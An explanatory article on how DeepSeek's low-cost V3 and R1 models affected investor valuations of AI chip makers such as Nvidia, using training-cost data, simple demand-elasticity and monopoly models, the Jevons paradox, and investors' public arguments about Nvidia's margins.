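# How investors price chip makers when training a frontier AI model suddenly becomes cheaper

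## Why a cheaper model mattered to chip shareholders

The makers of artificial intelligence (AI) chips sell much of their output to a few very large customers, who use it to build and run AI models. When a laboratory shows that it can train a leading model on far fewer chips, investors have to re-estimate chip makers' earnings. Sales may fall because each model needs less hardware, or rise because cheaper AI attracts more users. Chip makers may also keep their sales but lose the power to charge high prices. The most abrupt case came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value after a Chinese company, DeepSeek, drew wide attention with an inexpensive model called R1. Whether such a loss makes sense depends on the source of a chip maker's profits, which may be a temporary shortage, a lasting hold on the market, or neither.

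### The supply chain

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed to draw images on screens. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's processors under contract, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Part of what a customer pays for an Nvidia accelerator goes to these suppliers, so a fall in orders would affect their shareholders too.

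The largest buyers of AI chips are the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centres. Meta buys on a similar scale for its own services. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, which are among the most capable available at the time, and rent much of their hardware from the hyperscalers. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that invested in 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021 and spun off the laboratory in May 2023, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

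Laboratories need accelerators for training and inference. In training, the chips process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run ends after weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. Both use compute, which means the amount of computation or the chip time that supplies it. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour.

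### What investors expected in January 2025

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price therefore reflects what investors expect those profits to be, with a discount for delay and risk:

value = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + profit in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. Most of a fast-growing company's value comes from the later terms. On 18 February 2025, three weeks after the fall, Nvidia's shares still cost 31 times the profit that analysts expected for its 2026 fiscal year, according to S&P Global (2025), so one year's profit covered about 3% of the price. News that doesn't affect this year's orders can still move the shares a lot if it changes what investors expect for the end of the decade.

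Those beliefs were optimistic but varied widely. S&P Global's *Assessing the Factors Driving Technology Investments* (2025), using mid-January data, put the consensus for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027 at nearly $224 billion. The most optimistic analysts thought the consensus could rise by $100 billion, and the most pessimistic thought revenue might fall $75 billion short of it. Analysts also expected Nvidia to keep about 75 cents of each dollar of data-centre sales in fiscal 2026 after the direct cost of making the product (its gross margin). These forecasts depended on Nvidia selling large volumes at high prices.

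Announcements by chip makers' customers supported expectations of high chip sales. On 3 January, Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) put the company's spending on AI data centres at about $80 billion for the fiscal year. On 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in US AI infrastructure over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, with Nvidia among the technology partners. On Friday 24 January, the last trading day before the fall in chip shares, Meta said it planned to spend $60–65 billion in 2025. Reuters' *Meta to spend up to $65 billion this year to power AI* (2025) compared this with $38–40 billion the year before and the $50.25 billion that analysts had expected for 2025.

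These budgets rested on the assumption that each generation of models would cost more to train than the last. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the going cost at $100 million and the cost of models in training at "more like $1 billion".

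### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The figure that upset this assumption was the training cost of V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek published in late December 2024 and then used as the base for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation in a short table. Pre-training, the long first stage, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed that each chip would cost $2 an hour to rent, which put the total at $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia developed for China to comply with US export controls.

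| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1: added stages (disclosed September 2025) | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

DeepSeek's pre-training took about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. By then, OpenAI and its peers were assembling clusters many times that size.

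The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for training V3, which some readers thought impossibly low. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, compared the computation V3 needs per token with the cluster's theoretical speed. On those inputs, the run would take roughly 0.7 million GPU-hours at full speed, so the reported total is feasible even if the chips reach only a quarter of their peak speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's count, and concluded that V3 follows the known relation between compute and model size.

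Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it activates only the specialised parts relevant to each token, which contain 37 billion. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) note in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that Google had already used the technique in 2020. DeepSeek refined it, did much of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, and reorganised the traffic between chips to make up for the H800's slow links.

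The technical report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure therefore omits any failed experiments on the way to the final design. It also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data, as Zvi Mowshowitz objected that week in *DeepSeek*, and the cost of the cluster, which DeepSeek owned rather than rented. A post that Mowshowitz reproduced gives the price of an H100 as $25,000. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million before any servers, networking or buildings.

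The figure also excludes the cost of turning V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring rule rewards the good attempts. DeepSeek did not disclose that cost until 17 September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* noted that the January version had lacked the number. The cost table in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 GPU-hours, most of them from two runs on 512 chips, one of about 198 hours for a prototype called R1-Zero and one of about 80 hours for R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly treats as an addition to the cost of V3. The table excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100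 chips.

### How much cheaper it really was

Investors compared V3's $5.576 million cost with figures for American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index estimates of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. By those estimates, V3 cost roughly a fourteenth as much as GPT-4 and a thirtieth as much as Llama. Mercer and colleagues repeat a cost ratio of one to fifty.

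These comparisons mix different kinds of cost. Epoch AI, whose work builds on the AI Index estimates, describes three ways of pricing a model: spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its life and adding the cost of energy, applying cloud rental rates, or also counting research staff and experiments. Each method produces a different figure for the same model. Executives' remarks are even vaguer. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million but did not specify which costs he was including.

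GPU-hours are a better measure because they don't depend on the hourly price of a chip. The developer Simon Willison noted that Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as V3. Its GPU-hour total is 11 times DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's own $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million, so almost two-thirds of the $170 million estimate reflects a higher hourly price. Llama needed 11 times as many GPU-hours because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as the 37 billion that V3 activates.

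An elevenfold saving is still large. Patel and colleagues compare it with a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and they point out that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model to which people were comparing V3, dated from May 2024. Their argument explains a good part of the gap with older models but less of the gap with Llama 3.1-405B, which came out only five months before V3. At a fourfold yearly rate, five months of progress yields less than a twofold saving. Meta had chosen an expensive design, and chip shareholders in January 2025 had to wonder how many other customers had done the same.

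The SemiAnalysis article of 31 January was the most detailed challenge to the headline number. Patel and colleagues disputed the use of "$6M" as the cost of the model, though not the GPU-hours. They compared it to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the whole bill. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them.

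These are outside estimates, and the same machines were shared between High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's research and customer service, so attributing the whole $1.6 billion to one model would be about as misleading as attributing $5.576 million to it. Patel and colleagues also took DeepSeek's silence about R1's compute as a sign that the amount was large, but that guess fits poorly with the 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek later disclosed.

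Both numbers are useful for valuing Nvidia. The cost of the final run indicates what a competitor would have to spend to repeat the work once DeepSeek had published the method. The size of the fleet indicates how many chips a laboratory buys to find such a method, and by that measure DeepSeek looked like a substantial customer.

### The price of using R1

The low price of using DeepSeek's model alarmed the market, as did the low cost of training it. Developers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) pay one rate per million tokens of text they send and another per million tokens they receive. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, its equivalent model. A job with a million tokens each way therefore cost $2.74 with DeepSeek and $75 with OpenAI, about 27 times as much. The gap between R1 and general-purpose models was smaller.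 Taboga lists GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10.

R1's low price did not necessarily mean that it was cheap to run. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was serving it at cost to win market share, and they noted that Google already offered a comparable reasoning model for less. But DeepSeek had also reduced the cost of running its models. V3 and R1 compress the working memory that a model keeps during a conversation by about 93%, according to SemiAnalysis, so each chip can serve more users. R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. As Taboga observes, this tied the price of using R1 to the cost of renting accelerators, because any cloud company could offer the same model if DeepSeek charged too much.

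### Three pieces of news in one

Investors thus received several distinct facts within a few weeks and tended to treat them as one. The V3 report showed that training a model near the frontier could take a small fraction of the chips that a company like Meta had used, and slower ones. This bears directly on how many accelerators laboratories buy for training. Taboga calls this finding news about the production function for AI, the relation between the computing used and the capability produced. The report had been public for a month when the shares fell.

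R1's prices concerned the cost of running models, known as inference. Cheaper inference means less chip time for each answer, but people may ask for so many more answers that total chip use rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. R1 made total use even harder to estimate, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps and therefore use more compute per question than models that reply at once.

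Investors also learned that a little-known rival could match the leaders. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, R1 scored 79.8% against 79.2% for o1. It trailed on graduate-level science questions, by 71.5% to 75.7%, and by much more on a test of factual recall. Stratechery judged R1 competitive with o1 but not in the lead, and noted that OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger successor, o3. Still, OpenAI had announced o1 only in September 2024, and four months later anyone could download a model close to it. This most directly affected the laboratories that sold access to such models. The danger to Nvidia was indirect, through the investors who paid for the laboratories' chips. Stargate was counting on SoftBank and others for its first money, and they had less reason to finance a lead that a competitor could close so quickly.

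## What economic theory predicts for a chip seller

Demand for accelerators is a derived demand, which exists only because people want what the chips help to produce. Alfred Marshall explained the idea in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with a flour mill and an oven, which bakers need only because people want bread. AI companies likewise buy or rent accelerators because customers pay for the answers, programs and images that models produce.

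Whether extra use of cheaper AI makes up for the chip time saved on each task depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if this number is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

### A small model

The following model is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that a unit of AI service, such as a fixed number of answers, needs k units of compute, and that each unit of compute costs w. If compute is the only cost and AI companies compete, the service sells for wk. With a constant elasticity e, customers buy A × (wk)^(−e) units of service, where A stands for the size of the market. Each of those units needs k units of compute, so:

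compute demand = k × A × (wk)^(−e) = A × w^(−e) × k^(1−e)

If the price of compute stays the same, demand for it varies as k^(1−e). The table shows how demand changes when k falls tenfold, which is close to the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours between DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

| Elasticity of service demand | Price of the service | Service bought | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
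| 1 | × 0.1 | × 10 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 0.1 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

The same technical news can therefore cut chip sales by two-thirds or triple them. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell derive the equivalent result for energy in *The Rebound Effect* (2006). When efficiency improves by 1%, energy use changes by (elasticity − 1)%. In their example, drivers cover 0.1% more distance for each 1% fall in the fuel cost per kilometre, an elasticity of 0.1, so cars that are 10% more efficient use about 9% less petrol.

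The model assumes that all AI companies adopt the cheaper method at once, that they pass the whole saving on to customers, and that nothing else changes, including incomes and the quality of AI models. If the companies kept their prices unchanged, customers would have no reason to buy more, and compute demand would fall by the full 90%. R1's open weights made that outcome less likely by letting cloud companies compete on price.

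A constant elasticity is a strong assumption over a tenfold price change. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency mining, points out that elasticity changes with the price along a straight-line demand curve. An economist who measures how customers respond to a 10% discount learns little about how they would respond to a 90% one. Existing estimates also don't settle whether the elasticity is above or below one. The estimates the paper collects for cloud computing range from about 0.5 to 1.2.

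### Jevons and coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the best-known argument for the elastic case in 1865. He thought more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal sooner, while some of his contemporaries hoped they would make it last longer. Jevons reasoned that if a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved design saves.

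He supported this with figures from Scotland, where ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton to less than a third while their total coal use rose tenfold. Steam engines had also become ten to fifteen times as efficient in under a century, and each improvement made them worth using for jobs that horses, wind or water had done. Thomas Savery's early engine burned so much coal per job that few people used it, so its total coal consumption was small.

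In the model above, the Jevons paradox occurs only if e is greater than one. Jevons applied his argument to manufacturing, where a cheaper product could attract new buyers. He excluded household fires because he thought that if families burned less coal at home, most of the saved coal would remain for later generations.

The Scottish figures also reflect more than cheaper smelting. Fitting them to the model with a constant coal price would require an elasticity of about 3, even though coal was only part of the cost of iron. A growing economy and the building of railways raised demand for iron in the same period. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, count extra use as an effect of efficiency only if efficiency caused it. Similarly, a fall in training costs may not explain all of a later rise in chip sales, because AI use may have been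 growing anyway.

Modern energy research gives Jevons limited support. Gillingham and colleagues found that people use more of a service when it becomes more efficient, but found little evidence that the increase cancels the whole energy saving. Borenstein (2013) reached the same view from calculations for cars and lighting in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*. One reason is that people eventually have enough of a service. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the response to more efficient heating to shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than 22°C. They also note that efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which offsets part of the saving in running costs.

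AI differs from home heating in both respects. DeepSeek published its method, so other laboratories could copy much of it without buying special equipment. This is close to what Gillingham and colleagues call a zero-cost breakthrough, an improvement in efficiency that leaves a product's price and other features unchanged. Customers may also be further from having as much as they want. In *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, published in Fortune on the day of the fall, Kahn (2025) wrote that high running costs had kept businesses from finding profitable uses for AI. If so, many possible uses depended on a lower price, much as steam ploughing and shipping depended on a more economical engine in Jevons's day. Kahn also wrote that the paradox requires fairly elastic demand, a condition that popular accounts often leave out.

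### When compute is only part of the cost

A bank that uses AI to answer its customers pays for compute, software, staff to check difficult cases, and lawyers. Suppose that compute is half the cost of the service and that the other half can't change. If each unit of service then needs only a tenth as much compute, the total cost per unit falls by only 45%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 2.5 times as much service, so compute demand falls to about a quarter of its old level. If compute had been the only cost, compute demand would have more than tripled.

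Even free compute would only halve the price of this service and raise its sales 2.8-fold. For chip sales to hold steady after a tenfold saving, compute would have to make up about 87% of the original cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that use AI to evaluate work. Cheaper models may not lead to many more evaluations if fitting them into a company's procedures and reviewing the results costs more than running the model.

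*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which projects AI's electricity use, takes this reasoning furthest. It assumes elasticities of only 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that electricity and compute are a small part of the value of AI services. With those elasticities, compute demand in the small model falls to between 16% and 50% of its old level after a tenfold saving. The elasticity range is an assumption based on studies of internet services, not a measurement of how AI customers behave, and it largely rules out the Jevons paradox from the start.

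Other inputs do not have to stay fixed, however. The bank may respond to cheaper AI by letting software handle calls that its staff used to take. In that case it buys more compute even if its customers make no more calls than before. The economist John Hicks worked out in 1932 how to combine the two responses. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version for the case in which the prices of the other inputs don't change:

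λ = s × e + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is compute's share of the total cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces other inputs with compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to them. The result, λ, replaces e in the model, so for small changes compute demand varies as k^(1−λ).

Substitution between AI and staff can reverse the prediction. Suppose compute is 10% of a service's cost and the elasticity of demand for the service is 0.5. More efficient models then reduce chip sales if the company can hardly replace staff with AI (σ = 0.2, λ = 0.23), but increase them if it can do so easily (σ = 2, λ = 1.85). Much of the disagreement about the Jevons paradox in AI is therefore about whether AI does work that companies now pay people to do.

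Marshall argued that buyers respond little to the price of an input that is a small part of their costs. His example was plasterers, whose wages could rise by half without adding much to the cost of a house. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, sets out Hicks's correction to this rule. A small cost share makes demand for the input less elastic only if customers respond to the product's price more strongly than producers switch between inputs. If producers switch more readily, a small share makes demand more elastic.

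Hicks's formula becomes unreliable for a change as large as tenfold because the cost share moves. Chirinko and Mallick show that the share stays constant only when σ equals one. In the bank example, compute falls from 50% of the cost to 9%. Holding the share at 50% would put compute demand at 56% of its old level, but the full calculation gives 25%.

### Three market positions

Demand for compute determines how many chips the industry can sell at a given price. A chip maker's earnings also depend on how that price responds to changes in demand, and therefore on the company's position in the market.

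In a commodity position, buyers can get equivalent chips from many suppliers, and competition keeps the price of compute at its cost, including a normal return on capital. Cheaper training therefore changes only the volume sold. If demand is elastic enough to triple sales, as in the Jevons paradox, suppliers must build about three times the capacity, and each dollar they invest earns the same return as before. If demand is inelastic, suppliers have too many factories and lose money until some close.

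The result is different in a shortage, when suppliers can't expand quickly and the amount of compute is fixed for a year or two. If many sellers take the market price as given, the price moves until buyers want exactly the amount available. Setting compute demand in the model equal to that amount and solving for the price w shows that w is proportional to k^((1−e)/e).

| Position | What changes after a tenfold fall in k | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
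|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity supply | Quantity of compute sold | × 0.32 | × 1 | × 3.2 |
| Fixed supply, many sellers | Price of compute | × 0.10 | × 1 | × 2.15 |

Profits change by a larger percentage than prices. If a chip costs 10 to make and sells for 40 during a shortage, the seller earns a scarcity rent of 30, a profit that exists only because supply can't yet meet demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price rises to about 86 and the rent to 76. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a price of 4, but sellers would stop making chips if the price fell below their cost. The price therefore settles at 10, sales fall to 63% of the old volume, and the rent disappears.

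Scarcity rent also ends when supply catches up with demand. High prices encourage suppliers to expand, which pushes the price back towards 10. Investors who know that profits come from a shortage therefore have to estimate both how long it will last and how demand will respond to cheaper AI. The shortage will last longer if a breakthrough raises demand, and may end at once if demand falls.

Marshall listed four conditions under which an input in short supply can become very expensive. Producers must lack a good substitute for it, and customers must be unwilling to give up the finished product. The input must be a small part of the total cost (the condition Hicks later corrected), and suppliers of the other inputs must accept lower prices when production falls. Producers will pay at most the price of the finished product minus the cost of the other inputs. For an accelerator, this maximum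 is the revenue from the AI service it can run, minus the cost of electricity, buildings and staff. When the computing needed per unit of service (k) falls tenfold, each chip can run ten times as much service, so the maximum rises unless the price of the service also falls at least tenfold.

### A sole supplier

A company that is the only source of compute can take advantage of that higher ceiling. Suppose that it costs the supplier c to make each unit of compute. It can choose the chip price so that the service sells for any price P, at which customers buy Q(P) units. Each unit of service needs k units of compute, which cost the supplier ck to make. Its profit is:

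profit = the maximum over P of (P − ck) × Q(P)

When k falls, ck falls and nothing else in the expression changes. If the supplier keeps P where it was, it sells the same amount of service at a lower cost and earns more. It would change P only if doing so earned it even more. A sole supplier free to set its price therefore never loses from greater efficiency, whether demand is elastic or inelastic.

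If each chip does ten times the work and the price of the service stays the same, the chip must cost ten times as much. For example, suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units of service at price P, and each unit of compute costs 10 to make.

| Case | Chip price | Price of the service | Service sold | Compute sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (k = 1) | 55 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |
| After (k = 0.1), supplier free to set its price | 505 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 4.95 | 2,450 |
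| After (k = 0.1), rivals hold the chip price at 55 | 55 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 9.45 | 425 |
| After (k = 0.1), rivals hold the chip price at 20 | 20 | 2 | 98 | 9.8 | 98 |

If the supplier can set its price freely, it sells 89% less compute at about nine times the price, and its profit rises by a fifth. If rivals offer an equally good chip at 55, customers won't pay 505, so the supplier has to match the rivals' price. Its profit then falls by 79% to 425, even if it keeps every customer. The market would have to grow about 4.8-fold to bring the profit back to 2,025, or almost sixfold if the supplier also lost a fifth of its sales to rivals. If competition pushed the chip price down to 20, the market would have to grow about 21-fold, and at a price of 10 no amount of growth would restore the profit.

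A chip price of about 299, rather than the full 505, would be enough to keep the supplier's profit at 2,025. That is still more than five times the original price, so even fairly expensive or inferior substitutes could hurt the supplier if they became good value at such prices.

The straight-line demand curve makes the outcome under competition look severe. At a service price of 5.5, customers already buy 94.5 units and would take only 100 if the service were free, so sales have little room to grow. If demand instead had a constant elasticity of 1.5, it would have no such limit. The supplier's best chip price would be 30 both before and after the breakthrough, and its profit would rise 3.2-fold through volume alone.

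The effect on chip sales also depends on the size of the breakthrough. At the starting point on the straight-line demand curve, elasticity is 1.22, so a small gain in efficiency raises chip sales even if the chip price stays at 55. Sales stay at or above their original level for any saving in compute up to about 18%. With larger savings, they fall below it because customers are approaching the most compute they would ever use. So even if every past gain in efficiency helped the chip maker, an investor could be wrong to expect the same from a much larger one.

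Whether a cost breakthrough helps or hurts a chip maker with high margins therefore depends mainly on substitutes and market growth. Substitutes limit how much the company can charge for a more productive chip. Growth in the use of AI, including uses that did not exist at the old price, determines whether it can sell enough chips to offset that limit. Kahn suggested that Nvidia's revenue could rise even if its market share fell, because the whole market would be larger. If a supplier's share drops from 80% to 60% and its profit per chip is unchanged, the market has to grow by a third to keep total profit level. If competition also cuts profit per chip by a third, the market has to double.

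Investors cannot tell from a high gross margin alone which situation a company is in. If a sole supplier has a constant direct cost per chip and charges its most profitable price, its margin equals one divided by the elasticity of demand for its chips. The 75% that analysts expected from Nvidia's data-centre business would correspond to an elasticity of about 1.33, which is favourable because it is above one. But a price-taking seller in a shortage could report the same 75% with any elasticity, because its margin depends on how short supply is. Investors need evidence from outside the accounts, such as how quickly suppliers can expand and whether buyers have begun to use other chips.

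### The chips already installed

The calculations so far assume that customers buy compute afresh in each period. In practice they buy chips that last for years, so a chip maker's sales depend on how much computing capacity customers want to add to what they already own.

Suppose AI companies own 100 accelerators and plan to buy 50 more over the next year, for a total of 150. If they then decide that 120 will be enough because of a more efficient method, they buy only 20. The fleet is 20% smaller than planned, but the chip maker's sales are 60% lower. If the companies instead raise their target by 20% to 180, they buy 80 accelerators, and sales are 60% higher than planned.

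Replacement purchases soften the effect. If 20 of the original 100 chips wear out during the year, planned purchases fall from 70 to 40, or by 43%. Once the fleet stops growing, the buyer only replaces worn-out chips. If chips last five years, a fleet of 150 needs 30 new ones a year and a fleet of 120 needs 24. Long-run annual sales are 20% lower, in proportion to the fleet, compared with 43% lower in the first year. A sudden drop in orders can therefore be larger than the fall in long-run demand, and it can happen while the total amount of computing in use is still growing.

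The initial drop is larger because a better method can make existing chips more productive as soon as engineers install the software, whereas customers need months or years to find new uses for cheaper AI. Demand may therefore be inelastic at first and elastic later. With a short-run elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold saving means that companies need only 32 chips for every 100 they needed before, even after they use more AI in response to the lower price. They don't need more chips until demand has grown another 3.2-fold, which takes about 20 months if demand doubles every year for other reasons. The chip maker could therefore go through a severe slump even if the Jevons paradox holds by the end of the decade.

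A slump that ended when investors expected would hurt the share price less than sales. At the valuation S&P Global reported in February 2025, a year of Nvidia's expected profit was worth about 3% of its share price. Losing a full year's profit would therefore explain only a small part of the nearly 17% one-day fall that Kahn reported. To justify the rest, investors had to expect lower profits for many years, believe the risk had increased, or think the shares had been too expensive before.

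Old chips also limit what a sole supplier can charge. In the numerical example, the supplier wants to raise its price from 55 to 505 because each chip has become more productive. The chips it sold earlier have improved by as much, and their owners can rent out the capacity they no longer need. Until customers are using that capacity or the chips have worn out, the supplier has to compete with the chips it has already sold.

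### When laboratories spend the saving on better models

In the economic model so far, the quality of the AI service stays the same. But a laboratory that learns to train today's AI model with a tenth of the compute can instead keep its cluster and train a better one. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made this argument in an interview that Kahn quotes, saying there were "all sorts of ways of turning compute into better performance". A laboratory can run more experiments, train for longer, or have a model attempt a question many times and choose the best answer.

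Whether laboratories would buy fewer chips then depends on how much each further improvement is worth to them. Let a laboratory buy C units of compute. With k units needed for each standard amount of training work, it gets C/k units of useful work. If every tenfold increase in useful work adds the same value, the laboratory chooses C to maximise:

a × ln(C/k) − w × C

Here a measures how much the laboratory gains from better models. The best choice is C = a/w, which doesn't depend on k, so the laboratory buys as much compute as before and uses the whole saving to train a more capable model. This is an elasticity of one. If each tenfold increase is worth more than the last, for example because a somewhat better model can take over whole jobs, the laboratory buys more compute and the elasticity is above one. If each is worth less, it buys less and the elasticity is below one.

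*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues for the high end of this range. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute, and according to the paper, demand has no natural saturation point as long as this continues. That is a good reason to expect demand for AI to behave differently from demand for home heating, but it doesn't establish that demand is unlimited. Customers must still value a better answer at more than it costs, and extra compute doesn't improve an answer that is already correct.

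The calculation also counts only what the laboratory itself can earn. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 four months after o1 was announced, and gave the resulting model away. If competitors can copy each advance that quickly, a laboratory has less time to charge for its lead. Then a falls, and the compute the laboratory buys falls in the same proportion. Users might benefit just as much from better models, but laboratories would have less reason and less money to buy the chips needed to train them.

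## What investors and analysts argued

Most people who argued publicly about Nvidia in late January 2025 expected AI use to grow, but they disagreed about how many chips that growth would need and how much Nvidia could charge for each. Many also had money or a reputation at stake.

### The case against Nvidia's margins

The most widely read argument for lower profits came from Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer in Brooklyn and former hedge-fund analyst. On the evening of Friday 24 January he wrote "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", a blog post of nearly 12,000 words on why investors might bet against the company. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he never placed such a bet. His post invited hedge funds to hire him as a consultant, and within days they were paying him $1,000 an hour.

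Emanuel focused mainly on gross margin. He put Nvidia's at about 75% overall and above 90% on its best data-centre products, and asked why one company should collect most of the profit from AI. He compared Nvidia with the makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Only three large companies make DRAM, yet by his figures their margins average around 20% and turn negative in bad years, so a small number of sellers is not enough to explain margins like Nvidia's.

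His explanation, summarised by Willison (2025) in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, had four parts. Nvidia's drivers, the software that lets a computer control its chips, work reliably on the Linux operating system. Most AI programmers know CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. Buying the networking company Mellanox gave Nvidia very fast connections between chips. Nvidia also spends its large profits on research that keeps it ahead.

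Emanuel thought competitors were weakening all four of Nvidia's advantages. Google and OpenAI had developed programming tools that could produce code for several makers' chips. Cerebras, a start-up, was building processors the size of a dinner plate so that less data had to travel between chips. Emanuel told MarketWatch that Nvidia's own customers, which were developing chips themselves, finally convinced him. Google had used its TPUs since 2016, Amazon was assembling more than 400,000 of its own chips for Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI had announced designs. TSMC would manufacture chips for any of them.

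A company that makes chips for its own use doesn't have to earn a margin on them, so it can save money even if they are much worse than Nvidia's. Suppose an Nvidia chip sells for 100 at a 75% margin, so it costs 25 to make. If a customer's own chip also costs 25 but does half the work, the customer needs two, which cost 50. Electricity and buildings reduce the saving. If they add 30 per chip, the same output costs 130 with Nvidia's chip and 110 with the customer's. The saving disappears if the customer's chip has less than about 42% of the performance of Nvidia's, and that is before the customer pays for design and software.

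Some customers had already met this standard. Kahn put Nvidia's share of AI computing in data centres at more than 80%, or as much as 98% excluding the chips that cloud companies design for their own use. These figures imply that the cloud companies' own chips did up to 18% of this computing. Usable substitutes therefore existed, but a few very large buyers had most of them.

Emanuel counted five threats to Nvidia and thought at least one would probably succeed. If each independently had a one-in-five chance, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. But a buyer who wants to leave Nvidia may need a good chip, good software and fast connections together. At the same odds, the chance of getting all three is below 1%. Google had managed it for its own use, which suggests that the odds were better than that for the largest customers and much worse for everyone else.

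Emanuel's argument about the share price depended on how long the high margins would last. He told MarketWatch that a company with unusual profits for only a couple of years doesn't deserve a price of 30 times earnings. On S&P Global's February figures, two years of Nvidia's expected profit covered about 6% of its share price, so investors who agreed with him about the margins had a strong reason to sell. Small disappointments also mattered, because gross profit would be about 14% lower if sales grew by 85% in a year instead of doubling and the margin slipped from 75% to 70%.

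### Optimisation as an alternative to paying Nvidia

Ben Thompson, who writes the subscription newsletter Stratechery, named two of the same advantages on 27 January: CUDA, and Nvidia's ability to combine many chips into one large virtual processor. He added that US laboratories had put little work into efficiency because buying better Nvidia hardware was easier. DeepSeek, which had only H800s with slower links between chips, did that work. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, which they could do only by writing in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA.

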